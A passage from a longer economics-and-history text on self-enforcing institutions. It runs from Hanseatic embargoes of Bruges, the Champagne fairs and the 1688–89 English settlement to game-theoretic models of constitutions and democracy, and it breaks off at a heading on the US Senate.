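German merchants in Bruges, the leading market in Flanders, belonged to a local association called the Kontor, which had six elected aldermen. The town granted the Germans trading privileges in 1252 but repeatedly violated those privileges. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their business to nearby Aardenburg, and after two years of negotiation they returned with a new agreement. Bruges honored this agreement with the Italians and Spaniards but not with the Germans.

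Greif attributes the difference to discipline. Any German who arrived in Bruges could join the Kontor, but it couldn't affect his standing at home, and it had no power over Germans who might arrive after the others had left. The German towns had that power, and they began to use it jointly. When Bremen refused to join the embargo of Norway, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges without help from other foreigners. Bruges honoured the charters that followed, and Flemish trade grew for about fifty years.

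Relations worsened again around 1350. Bruges would not compensate Germans for losses they had suffered in Flanders from the war between England and France. In 1356 the German towns held their first general assembly, or Diet, and took control of the Kontor. In 1358 they declared an embargo on Flanders, and the merchants moved to Dordrecht, in Holland. According to Museumsfernsehen's video *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, the towns' delegates used the name "towns of the German Hanse" for the first time that year. The penalty for any town or merchant that broke the embargo was permanent exclusion from the Hansa, as historians call the league.

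Bruges tried to split its opponents by offering privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which didn't belong to the Hansa, accepted, but Cologne, which was a member, refused. This is consistent with the threat of exclusion working, since only Cologne had membership to lose, though two towns are not much of a test. Grain became scarce, especially in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all the Hansa's demands. The new privileges spelled out the town's duties in enough detail that neither side could reinterpret them and everyone knew what would count as a breach.

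Greif treats the episode as strong evidence for his theory, and it does show why the Germans needed a league of towns behind the Kontor. But in his model a town gives way because it loses toll revenue, while Bruges seems to have given way because it was short of food. The embargo of Norway also worked by causing a famine. A league that controlled a necessity could make an embargo work despite a few defectors, but one that dealt in furs and wax might not have been able to.

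The model also implies that a sufficiently strong threat never has to be carried out, yet the Hansa carried this one out for two years. Greif argues that the parties were still learning what the league could do, and that after 1360 their disputes were mostly about privileges and security was no longer in question. But the settlement did not end the conflicts with Bruges. *Oost-Pruisische kooplieden vroegen subsidie tegen Brugge*, a Dutch article on a letter from the time of the embargo, records that new difficulties drove the merchants to Dordrecht again from 1388.

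### A judge who only keeps records

A guild helps merchants who share a home town or league. At a large fair, a merchant might buy on credit from a stranger he would never meet again. The Maghribis learned about people through letters, but a merchant at the fair would have had to find and question the stranger's previous partners.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a judge they called the law merchant, after the commercial law of medieval Europe. Before a deal, each merchant can pay the judge to say whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. The two then trade, and either may cheat. A merchant who is cheated can complain, at some expense, but only if he paid for the query beforehand. The judge investigates and awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment but does nothing else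 to him.

The most demanding of their numerical examples, converted here into livres, shows how this can be enough. An honest deal earns each merchant 30 livres, and a query costs 10. A merchant who cheats an honest partner makes 210, and making a complaint costs the victim 90. Half of any payment is lost in transfer, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The judge sets damages that cost the cheat 180 livres, which cancels the 180 he gained by cheating instead of trading honestly. The victim receives 90 of this, which covers what he spends on his complaint. The cheat pays because merchants refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. His future trade, at 20 livres a deal after the fee, is worth 20 × 9 = 180, so he would gain nothing by refusing to pay.

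Every incentive in this example is only just strong enough, so any change for the worse destroys the system. If the query costs 15 livres, future trade is worth only 135, and cheats stop paying damages. Victims then expect nothing and stop complaining, so the judge has nothing to record and cheating goes unpunished. Raising the damages would make matters worse, because even fewer cheats would pay. If traders are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, future trade is worth 380 livres, and the judge can set damages that cost the cheat anything from 180 to 380.

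The judge's rules give each merchant a private reason to pay for a query, which also helps to deter people from cheating others. A merchant who doesn't make a query can't complain to the judge if he is cheated, and his partner, knowing this, will cheat him. He therefore pays the fee of 10 livres to get an honest deal worth 30.

Even when nobody cheats and the judge has no unpaid judgments to report, merchants spend a third of their trading profits on checking with him. If they stopped, cheating would become profitable again. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that states later took over enforcement because of this expense. A court that can seize a debtor's goods doesn't need to keep every merchant informed about every other.

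### Bribing the judge

A judge whose only power is the record he keeps could threaten to report a false unpaid judgment against an honest merchant unless the merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the merchant may refuse even if he has no way to warn anyone else. He expects that if he pays once, the judge will demand a bribe every time, leaving him no future profit at the fair. If he refuses, he gives up one deal but keeps the rest of his trade. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing, so he has no reason to make the threat.

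In the example, however, this protection fails. A merchant who has paid a bribe loses nothing more by cheating his partner and leaving. Doing so earns him 200 livres after the query fee, minus the bribe, while his future trade is worth 180, so he would agree to any bribe below 20. A discount factor of 0.9 is enough for merchants to trade honestly, but they need about 0.91 to turn down a small bribe.

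A bribe from someone who really has an unpaid judgment is a more serious danger. He can pay the judge to hide it, cheat the next stranger and share the proceeds with the judge. Both of them gain, and the stranger can complain only to the judge who deceived him. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and offered no solution. They had shown only that a judge might prefer to keep his business honest.

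### Who enforced contracts at the fairs?

Milgrom and colleagues took much of their inspiration from the fairs of Champagne, a county east of Paris. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns. Flemish and French merchants sold cloth there to Italians who brought spices and luxuries. For much of the thirteenth century, the fairs were the centre of European trade. Many later writers cited them as proof that international commerce could thrive without the state.

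*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) showed that the fairs did have external enforcers. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1170s they were also appointing special fair-wardens. The wardens were princely officials who, by the 1260s, could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Litigants could appeal against them to higher courts, as a Genoese merchant did in 1306 after the wardens dismissed his claim against another Italian. Towns and religious houses ran competing courts, which foreign merchants also chose to use.

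The 1990 article had conceded some of this. It allowed that a judge might be a local official, and it noted that the fairs jailed cheats and didn't require queries; merchants could instead presume that anyone admitted was in good standing. But it claimed that such judges could do little to a merchant who had gone home. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that creditors could pursue him through other courts. In 1292, for example, Florentine merchants got a Venetian to pay a debt from the fairs after Florence put pressure on the court in Venice.

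The counts and their wardens had prisons in Champagne, but beyond its borders they often relied on the same sanction as the judge in the model, the loss of future trade. When men from Piacenza robbed merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzans unless they compensated the victims. In the 1280s the wardens threatened to exclude everyone from Artois because a toll-keeper there had imprisoned a merchant from Ypres. The model therefore describes part of how the fairs worked, even though it is a poor guide to who ran them.

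The counts protected merchants because the fairs made them rich, not because anyone compelled them to. This changed after Champagne passed in 1285 to the French crown, which had other priorities. In 1291 the king arrested Italian merchants and made them pay to go on trading. On 2 January 1297, with Flanders allied to England against him, his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. The town of Ypres alone lost an estimated 26,000 livres that year, about three times the record 8,383 livres that taxes on the other five fairs had brought in during 1296. Those taxes had fallen to 3,320 livres by 1298–99 and to 1,760 by about 1310.

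Earlier historians had dated the decline from about 1260 and blamed it on changes in money and cloth production. The tax figures support Edwards and Ogilvie, who blame royal policy but agree that wider European warfare later made the decline irreversible. The seizures also illustrate the problem in Greif's guild model, where a ruler gains more now by robbing merchants than he expects to earn from their trade. Flemish merchants could organise a boycott of the fairs, as they did in 1262 over mistreatment at a customs post, but the threat of losing trade does little to deter a king who wants to ruin the merchants' home country.

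### When members gain and outsiders pay

The fairs also raise a more general objection to guilds, which is that protection a guild wins for its own members is a poor substitute for general security and may stand in the way of it. Edwards and Ogilvie stress that the counts offered security to "all merchants", whatever association they belonged to, and did not sell the fair-towns privileges against foreigners. In her column *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, Ogilvie argues that trade flourished while rulers provided such services to everyone and moved elsewhere when rulers reserved them for favoured groups.

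Rulers gave foreign merchants the right to hold assemblies, elect consuls and serve on juries that tried their members. Greif argues that a ruler gains when merchants can punish him, because they then believe his promises and come to trade. An older explanation is that guilds were cartels, which merchants formed to keep out competitors and raise prices. Greif asks why powerful rulers would have let foreigners organise against them if that were true. He adds that a cartel reduces trade, whereas trade usually grew after merchants won the right to organise.

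Rulers may also have wanted money. In 1295 merchants from northern Italy offered to pay the count of Flanders for permission to set up headquarters in Ghent. It is also hard to tell what made trade grow, because merchants often won protection, privileges and an organisation at about the same time. Greif's best example is an agreement of 1161 between Genoa and the ruler of North Africa, after which Genoese trade there rose from less than 500 lire a year to 1,057. Customs duties fell only slightly, so security probably mattered more than the lower duties. But Genoa and the ruler were also political allies, and Greif says the agreement held because of the alliance.

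The two explanations are compatible, since a merchant who broke an embargo stood to lose his privileges at home. Greif notes that English guilds were not strict monopolies because they admitted outsiders for a fee. Still, the threat of losing membership could deter a merchant only if membership was worth more than staying out. Much of its value came from exclusive retail rights, at the expense of customers and excluded traders. Greif's model omits these groups and includes only the gains of the foreign town and the visiting merchants.

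A league that can stop its members from selling grain to Bruges can use the same discipline against competitors. Greif says the Hansa did so once its members' rights were secure, crushing rival groups of traders whether or not they were more efficient. Its members had no reason to object, because they shared the profits. The compliance condition does not include losses to outsiders. In 1284 those outsiders included Norwegians who went hungry as punishment for an attack on a German ship, though most of them had taken no part in it.

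## England's constitutional settlement of 1688–89

A foreign merchant could punish a ruler by taking his trade elsewhere, but most of the ruler's own subjects had nowhere to go. Leeson and Suarez (2016) argue in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* that the threat to stop dealing with someone, which makes people keep many private promises, therefore does little to restrain a king. Suing him was hardly better, since he appointed the judges. His subjects could rebel, and together they were often stronger than he was. But if only some rebelled, he would probably defeat and punish them, so each group would rise only if it expected others to join.

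In 1689 the English Parliament gave the crown to William III and Mary II and set written limits on the monarch's power. William had an army, and the limits could not enforce themselves. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) explains why a ruler in this position might still obey them. It treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens and applies this idea to England.

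### A sovereign and two groups of subjects

Weingast's game has a sovereign and two groups of citizens, A and B. The sovereign can rob both groups, one or neither. Each group then decides whether to challenge him, and a challenge succeeds only if both join. In that case they recover their property and he loses his throne.

The payoffs here are invented. If nobody robs anybody, the sovereign and each group have 10 a year. The sovereign can take 4 from any group he robs, and joining a challenge costs a group 1 whether or not it succeeds. If he robs both groups, they face these choices:

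| | B challenges | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | A 9, B 9, sovereign 0 | A 5, B 6, sovereign 18 |
| **A gives in** | A 6, B 5, sovereign 18 | A 6, B 6, sovereign 18 |

This is a coordination game. Each group does better by challenging if the other challenges (a payoff of 9 rather than 6), and by giving in if the other gives in (6 rather than 5).

The sovereign can avoid the risk of a joint challenge by robbing only A. B then has 10 if it stays out and 9 if it helps A, so it stays out. A gives in because it can't win alone. The sovereign ends the year with 14. He can also give B half of what he took, which leaves A with 6 and B with 12. In a single year, the sovereign robs at least one group in every equilibrium.

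Edward I made a bargain of this kind when he expelled England's Jews in 1290, despite a charter King John had confirmed in 1201 that allowed them to hold land and move about freely. According to Leeson and Suarez, the barons had asked for the expulsion in exchange for consenting to a new tax.

B has more reason to help A if it expects to need A's help later. Suppose the groups defend each other until one of them fails to, after which neither ever challenges again and the sovereign robs both every year. If B helps, it has 9 this year and 10 in every later year. If it takes half the proceeds instead, it has 12 this year and 6 in every later year. Helping is at least as good when

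9 + 10δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 6δ / (1 − δ),

which requires a discount factor of at least 3/7, or about 0.43. If the sovereign offers B everything he took from A, the threshold rises to 0.56. He might offer even more, since he can rob both groups once they have fallen out.

When the game repeats, the sovereign may respect both groups because he expects them to act together. But he may also rob both every year, or rob A every year and share with B. In the last equilibrium, he and B each have 12, more than if he respected everyone, so neither wants to change it. Weingast concluded that citizens would struggle to escape such unequal arrangements on their own.

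### What a written limit adds

Groups that are willing to defend each other still have to agree on what counts as robbery. Merchants might see a new customs duty as theft while landowners see it as ordinary revenue. Suppose the sovereign takes 4 from each group, and A thinks there is a probability p that B will challenge the sovereign. A's expected payoff from challenging is 9p + 5(1 − p), compared with 6 for giving in, so A challenges only if p is at least 25 per cent. If a failed rebellion lowers A's payoff by 5 instead of 1, p must be at least 63 per cent. Both groups may submit to something they both consider robbery because each doubts that the other will resist.

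A public document can remove much of this doubt if it describes a breach clearly enough that each group will recognise one and know that the other will too. The sovereign then expects both groups to react together to a breach, so he stays within the law. In this theory, a constitution works by coordinating citizens' reactions, and different limits on the sovereign might have worked as well if everyone had known what they were.

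The English settlement included limits whose breach was easy to recognise. In 1689 Parliament banned the king from forming a standing army, or keeping one in peacetime, without its consent. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that a king who planned to crush Parliament would now have to break the law early, which gave his opponents more time to organise.

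Citizens can also find a common standard outside a constitution. In *Missing Discussions*, Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2024) ask why thinkers in the Islamic world, who recognised that power could be abused, developed no tradition of arguing for institutional checks on rulers. They suggest that Islamic law covered so much of life that people could recognise a ruler's abuses and act together against them without such checks.

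### How the parties came to agree

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, were nearly always short of money. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year, under pressure and at 10 per cent interest, but his son Charles I didn't repay it until 1628. In 1640 Charles's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety. Parliament defeated him in a civil war and executed him in 1649, but it restored the monarchy in 1660. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

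From the early 1680s, the crown dealt with its opponents one group at a time. It attacked the Whigs, who had tried to keep the Catholic James II from inheriting the throne, by replacing the charters under which towns elected members of Parliament. In the mid-1680s, towns with new charters elected 104 members, only one of them a Whig. The Tories had supported the crown, but between 1686 and 1688 James turned on them too. Members of both parties then joined against him. His Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, landed with an army in November 1688, and James fled to France.

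These events fit Weingast's game well. James was safe while he attacked one party with the other's support, and fell after he had attacked both. According to Cox, Weingast thought the settlement mattered less for creating new rights than for coordinating support for old ones. But the game includes no foreign army, and without William's troops the two parties might have kept waiting for each other to act.

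In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) explain why William kept to the settlement. Parliament had removed two kings in forty years, and it had now written down what would provoke it to remove another. It also offered William enough tax revenue to fight France, which he was eager to do. In return, he accepted that he could not levy taxes, change the terms of loans or dismiss judges on his own authority.

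Even without this settlement, a king who wanted to borrow again should have had a reason to repay his debts. North and Weingast thought this reason was too weak in wartime. A king who might lose his throne by next year cares little about what lenders will think in ten years, so his discount factor falls just when he most needs their money. Parliament therefore had to restrain him during wars. It earmarked particular taxes for interest on each long-term loan and audited his spending of the money it granted. Parliament also established the Bank of England in 1694. The Bank handled the government's loans but could not lend to the king without Parliament's consent.

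Parliament could have seized people's property itself, and North and Weingast don't assume its members had better motives than the king. But only the crown could propose spending and only Parliament could authorise it, so neither could easily use public money to favour its supporters without the other's agreement. The courts had also become more independent, and the Whigs who came to dominate Parliament had supporters in commerce who disliked government interference. North and Weingast note that the crown lost power in the later eighteenth century, which weakened the restraints on Parliament.

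### Did lenders believe the promise?

North and Weingast looked for evidence in the market for government debt, where people stood to lose money if they trusted a dishonest king. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688, between 2 and 3 per cent of national income, to £16.7 million in 1697, about 40 per cent. By 1720 it was £54 million. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The government was borrowing far more at lower rates, which suggests that lenders thought the risk had fallen.

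Other researchers have questioned whether the settlement caused this. In *Constitutions and commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh (2002) found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, rose and fell with political instability, and moved together with Dutch rates. In a discussion paper of the same title, they report that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of holding British debt even increased in the decades after 1688. If English rates followed Dutch ones, some of their later fall may have come from lower interest rates across Europe. The 2002 abstract also claims that the volume of British debt remained low for nearly a century, which is hard to reconcile with North and Weingast's figures, which put the debt at about a year's national income in 1720.

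The political scientist David Stasavage compared interest rates with party control of Parliament and concluded that the government's credibility after 1688 rose and fell according to which party controlled the two houses. The Bank of England was closely tied to the Whigs, so lenders had reason to watch elections. This counts against the idea that a constitution made debt safe, because it suggests that lenders were relying on their political allies to stay in power.

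Gregory Clark tested the wider claim that private property had become safer. If people had feared confiscation before 1688, they would have demanded a higher return on property to make up for the risk, and that return should have fallen afterwards. According to Cox, Clark examined land, houses, tithes and other assets that charities owned between 1540 and 1837, and found no such fall.

### Cox's defence

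Cox accepts much of this but argues that the Stuarts had mainly threatened Parliament's rights, not the ordinary property of their subjects. He therefore thinks the critics should have looked for changes in the dealings between king and Parliament.

The most important change was that Parliament granted taxes for limited periods. James II had most of his revenue for life. William at first received the customs duties for six months, then for another six months, and later for a year, four years and five years. To measure how much Parliament could take away, Cox used the formula

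T / (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T),

where T is yearly revenue that will lapse in n years unless Parliament renews it, P is permanent revenue, and r is a discount rate of 10 per cent. (This T has nothing to do with the payoff from cheating.) For James the result is about 7 per cent. For William it is 69 per cent, even if one credits him from the start with the permanent income he received later.

Parliament also gained control over new borrowing in 1693, when William agreed that long-term national debt would require its consent. He badly needed money for his war, and some of his customs revenue was about to expire. North and Weingast had stressed Parliament's power to block default, but Cox objects that nobody can veto a default when the earmarked taxes fall short, since either side can cause one by refusing to approve new taxes. Control over new loans was more useful, because it stopped the king from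 borrowing to get around Parliament's refusal to grant taxes.

| Measure | Before the settlement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Crown income that Parliament could let lapse, discounted | 7% (James II) | 69% (William and Mary) |
| Loans authorised by Parliament each year, as a share of crown income | 5% (1685–88) | 75% (1688–90) |
| Yearly tax receipts | £1.53 million on average (1665–85) | About three times as much by 1700 |
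| Long-term funded debt | None | £29.6 million by 1715 |

War explains some of these increases, but Parliament was still authorising loans worth 46 per cent of crown income in 1699–1700, after peace had returned. During Charles II's war with the Dutch in 1672–74, it had authorised no more than in the peaceful years that followed.

On interest rates, Cox replies that lenders usually respond to an untrustworthy king by lending less or for a shorter time, because charging him more is risky when it increases what he gains by not paying. Nobody had voluntarily lent long-term to the English crown before 1693, so the long-term rate until then was in effect prohibitive. This does not show up in statistics that include only loans that were made. The long-term rate then fell from about 13.5 per cent in 1694 to 8.5 per cent in 1699.

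Cox also doubts that charities' land was ever a main target for a greedy king. The right to build a road or improve a river was more vulnerable, because an investor had to buy it from the king or Parliament, and the king could then sell a competing right. The economist Dan Bogart found that investors completed about as much work on roads and rivers in the fifteen years from 1695 to 1709 as in the eighty-five years from 1604 to 1688.

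Cox's case for a sharp change in public finance is convincing, though the change dates from 1693 as much as from 1689. The evidence that private property in general became safer is much weaker. Cheap credit didn't require a limited monarchy, since absolutist France could borrow at 5 per cent in the early 1690s while England was paying 10. Cox explains that French kings controlled their taxes and could pledge them to lenders, whereas English kings had to ask Parliament. Lenders wanted a borrower who could raise the money, which in England turned out to be king and Parliament together.

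Cox's account also changes who punishes the king and how. Deposing him could start a war, and cutting off his money could cause England to lose a war, so neither threat was fully credible. In the decades after 1689, Parliament developed a less drastic sanction. It held ministers responsible for the king's acts and forced out those whose advice it disliked. The king kept his throne and usually his revenue, and Parliament could use the sanction even for quite small offences. Weingast's game has only one punishment, which is too drastic for an offence such as misspending a grant.

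### Magna Carta's two attempts

England had tried written limits on its rulers much earlier. Leeson and Suarez use Magna Carta to test three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. Such a constitution must state the ruler's limits clearly and publicly, leave both ruler and subjects better off than they would be without it, and serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

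The charter of 1215 met only the third condition. It protected barons, clergy, knights, townsmen and free men generally, but it required King John to return property he had seized "unjustly" without defining the word. Few people outside a handful of communities knew what it contained. The charter set up a court of twenty-five barons, chosen by the rebels, who could seize the king's property if he broke his promises. John accepted the charter while the rebels held London, and within three months the two sides were at war again.

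John's son Henry III reissued Magna Carta in 1216 and 1217 without the barons' court or the clauses on restoring property, and a separate charter set out the rules for royal forests. In 1225, when Henry needed money for an army in France, he confirmed Magna Carta in exchange for a tax. Officials had it read aloud in county courts. The new versions weakened the barons' power to punish the king, so Henry preferred the agreement to war. In terms of the compliance condition, John's charter had raised the penalty for a breach but left him so little to gain from complying that he chose to fight.

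Leeson and Suarez conclude that the later charter effectively constrained government. This seems generous, since Henry was fighting his barons again within forty years. Their evidence is also limited to one failure and one success, and knowing both outcomes made it easier to judge whether a clause was "sufficiently clear". But the charter of 1215 is good evidence that a harsher penalty can't make an agreement last if one party doesn't want it.

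*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) offers a reason why a ruler might want limits on himself. Leaders need supporters to win power, but once they have won, they are tempted not to pay them. A leader whom supporters can hold to his promises will find it easier to recruit them, and so may defeat a rival who answers to nobody.

### Citizens or officials?

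*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* observes that many states, past and present, have had constitutions that did nothing for the rule of law. In it, Greif argues that the main check on rulers comes from the administrators they need to carry out policy, rather than from ordinary citizens. A king can order a tax, but administrators have to assess it, collect it and seize the cattle of those who won't pay. If they refuse, the order fails without anyone rebelling. On this account, constitutional rules reflect how much power administrators already have.

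English history offers some support for this. North and Weingast report that Parliament destroyed the central machinery for enforcing royal commands in 1641, and that the lack of this machinery later kept both king and Parliament from interfering with property. They add that the opponents of Charles I would probably have lost if he had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did.

But officials have a coordination problem too. The Stuarts dismissed Chief Justice Coke in 1616 and Chief Justice Crew in 1627 for ruling against them, and eventually had judges who mostly agreed with them. A king can replace one judge who refuses, but would have trouble replacing all of them at once. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) therefore combine the two theories by arguing that written law mainly coordinates government officials. Administrators can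 use well-known human rights laws to predict what their colleagues are likely to do when a ruler orders them to violate somebody's rights.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extend the argument from constitutions to law in general. They object that most theories of law assume either a government able to enforce it or people naturally inclined to obey, and their model assumes neither. Instead, ordinary people punish wrongdoers by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations. Those who punish need a reason to take part and a common standard for what deserves punishment. Collective punishment becomes law when an institution can state and revise this standard.

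The model predicts that this will work only if the standard is stable, public, clear and general, qualities people usually admire in law for moral reasons. Generality matters because, much as in the game with two groups, people who get nothing from a rule have little reason to help enforce it. Hadfield and Weingast concede that they can't yet explain how to build such an order where none exists.

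The quiet years after 1689 don't show which of these theories is right, because when a threat of rebellion or mass refusal works, neither happens. The theories are also hard to test because the landed families that elected Parliament supplied many of the local magistrates and army officers. The officers who deserted James in November 1688 were refusing to carry out his orders, which fits Greif's theory, but they also belonged to the groups he had offended.

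Better evidence would come from places where these things changed separately. If a ruler acquires his own paid officials or soldiers while the constitution and the divisions among his subjects stay the same, Greif's theory predicts more abuses, while Weingast's does not necessarily. If a government publishes clearer limits without changing its staff, a fall in abuses would support one of the coordination theories. Officials' letters might show whether they feared a revolt or expected their colleagues to refuse orders. Evidence that people stopped shunning lawbreakers once the rules became vague or began to favour one group, while the police remained as strong as before, would support Hadfield and Weingast's theory.

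Cox's emphasis on money also suggests comparing kings who faced similar laws but had different incomes. In the 1630s new customs duties nearly made Charles I solvent, and he governed without calling Parliament. William III could never do the same, because much of his revenue was always about to expire.

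## Elections and regional compromise in the United States before the Civil War

William III's revenue was always about to run out, but he was king for life. Elected leaders hold office only for a limited term. A president who loses an election has to hand the treasury, the police and the army to an opponent, although he still commands all of them on the day of the count. A challenger who loses has to accept the result and wait years for another election. No outside power forces either of them to comply.

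### Why losers wait

The political scientist Adam Przeworski (1999), in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, imagined a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The losers might do better in the short run by rebelling, and the winners by never tossing the coin again. But both may comply if they expect to take turns. Democracy lasts if both the current winner and the current loser expect to do better under the rules, including their chance of governing later, than by fighting.

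Suppose that two parties divide a national income of 10 each term, with 6 going to the winner's supporters and 4 to the loser's. The discount factor from one term to the next is 0.8. If the loser has a probability p of winning each later election, accepting defeat is worth

4 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) × (4 + 2p) = 20 + 8p.

If the loser fights, it has an even chance of taking the whole income for good, and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting destroys a tenth of the income, so the expected value of fighting is 0.5 × 9 / (1 − 0.8) = 22.5. The loser therefore accepts defeat if its chance of winning later is above 31 per cent. This threshold rises if the winner takes more of the income.

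| Winner's share of 10 | Value of accepting defeat | Chance of winning later that the loser needs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 + 8p | 31% |
| 7 | 15 + 16p | 47% |
| 8 | 10 + 24p | 52% |
| 9 | 5 + 32p | 55% |

The two parties' chances add up to 100 per cent, so they can't both be above 52. Once the winner takes 8, at least one party will fight whenever it loses. Democracy in this example needs a limit on what the winner can take.

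### Why rich democracies last

In *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*, Przeworski (2004) calculated how often democracies collapsed between 1950 and 1999. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power.

| Income per head | Risk of collapse each year | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 8.9% | 11 years |
| $1,001–3,000 | 3.7% | 27 years |
| $3,001–6,055 | 1.6% | 61 years |
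| Above $6,055 | No collapses | |

The richest country to lose its democracy was Argentina, in 1976. Thirty-five democracies spent a combined total of about 1,000 years above its level of income, and none of them fell. Przeworski concluded that democracy lasts forever in such countries, but this evidence is not enough to establish that. Even if each democracy had a 1 in 500 chance of collapsing each year, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no collapse in 1,000 years.

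If every income in the example were ten times larger, the loser would make the same choice, because accepting defeat and fighting would both be worth ten times as much. Przeworski finds that losers are more likely to accept defeat in richer countries only by adding an assumption, which he warns is crucial. A factory owner who backs a failed coup may lose his factory and have to work there as an engineer, and he then enjoys his income less than when he lived on profits. He has more to lose in this way in a richer country, so he will accept more redistribution before he backs a coup. By the same reasoning, workers in a rich country will settle for less redistribution.

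Przeworski (2005) argues in *Democracy as an equilibrium* that democracy can last without a constitution, because the parties' own interests limit how much they redistribute. A party that might provoke a rebellion by taking 9 has good reason to take only 6. If he is right, written limits matter less than Weingast thought. But a party could misjudge how much its opponents will tolerate, and it can at least learn from a written limit where they expect it to stop.

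### What an election date adds

Przeworski's argument explains why parties might take turns in power, but they could also do that by tossing a coin instead of holding elections. Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) adds that parties who dislike risk would rather let one of them govern permanently and pay the other a fixed share. Przeworski had answered this kind of objection in 1999, arguing that no contract could cover everything a permanent ruler might decide, and that the ruler would use the remaining discretion to weaken the other side. Przeworski also argues that votes show each party how many people might fight for the other, although he concedes that numbers are a poor guide once professionals do the fighting. Fearon thinks elections would be a bizarrely elaborate way to randomise, and looks for their value in the information they give citizens.

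His model extends Weingast's game of a sovereign and two groups to a large population. A ruler shares part of the country's revenue among the citizens and keeps the rest, and they can depose her if enough of them protest. Suppose the revenue is 1,000 a year, there are 100 citizens and the discount factor is 0.9. The ruler can steal all 1,000 once and lose office, or keep 100 every year, which is also worth 1,000. So the citizens can get up to 9 each a year, as long as she expects enough of them to protest if she takes more.

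This works if everyone can see what everyone else receives. But a citizen who gets nothing may not know whether the ruler has robbed anybody else, and if he protests alone, few people will notice. Fearon shows that when people cannot see small protests, the ruler takes everything in any equilibrium without rebellions.

A scheduled election gives citizens a public signal. They all know the date, so if the ruler cancels the vote, each of them notices and knows that the others have noticed too. If she holds it, the count combines what each of them knows about her conduct. They can then protest together if she refuses to leave after losing or rigs the vote so blatantly that everyone notices.

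Elections also prevent needless rebellions. Suppose a ruler gives the citizens 72 out of 100 each year, but bad luck wipes this out one year in five, and the citizens can't tell bad luck from theft. On average they receive 57.6. Without elections, they have to rebel in every bad year, because otherwise she could steal from them and blame bad luck. If each rebellion uses up 50, they lose an average of 10 a year and are left with 47.6. With elections, they can vote her out in a bad year instead. She leaves because they would otherwise depose her, so they avoid the losses from rebellion and keep the full 57.6.

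Fearon identifies gradual cheating as the weak point. A ruler can ban one opponent, buy a television station and then fill the electoral commission with supporters, and no single step may be clear enough to make people protest together. Observers can help by announcing that a vote was unfair, as they did in Ukraine in the winter of 2004–05, when their reports prompted the protests that unseated the incumbents. But when observer groups disagree, citizens are as uncertain as before.

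Voters could also punish a rule-breaker at the next election without having to protest. In a survey experiment published in 2020, the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures. Only a small fraction of respondents put democratic principles ahead of their party or preferred policies, and strong partisans were the least willing to do so. A leader who breaks the rules one at a time may therefore keep most of his supporters even if they notice.

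### A constitution that lowered the stakes

According to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a forerunner of a book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, more than half of constitutions will not last twenty years. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years, a risk of about 4 per cent a year. An abstract by Sonia Mittal and Weingast on the website PolicyEd instead gives sixteen years as the lifespan of the median democracy. That is a different measure, since a country can replace its constitution and remain a democracy, as Sweden did in the 1970s.

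The United States has kept the same constitution since 1789, despite a civil war. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises three conditions that Weingast and Mittal think a lasting constitution must meet. It must limit what the government can do, so that losing an election isn't a disaster. Citizens must agree on what the limits are, as in Weingast's account of England. The constitution must also adapt when population or technology changes, so that people still accept the limits.

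Southern slaveholders had their ownership of other people at stake in national politics. Weingast (2002), in *American Civil War Project*, argues that the Constitution had to protect slavery to meet the participation condition, because the South would not otherwise have joined the union. The Constitution left property law to the states, made it hard to tax slaves heavily and let Congress pass laws for the return of people who escaped. Congress could not ban the import of slaves until 1808. The South also got extra seats in the House of Representatives, because the Constitution counted each slave as three-fifths of a person.

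White politicians in both regions kept this bargain, and it harmed enslaved people, who were not parties to it and numbered nearly four million by 1860. The compliance condition does not include their suffering, just as it did not include outsiders' losses in the case of the merchant guilds.

Weingast also lists the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Slaveholders may not have valued this kind of protection so highly. *Slavery and Just Compensation in American Constitutionalism*, a study of eighty-one state constitutions from before the war, found that proslavery delegates were ambivalent about such clauses. A promise of payment protected the value of their slaves, but it also implied that a government could take them. Slaveholders who expected to control a state's politics generally opposed such clauses.

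### Equal numbers in the Senate

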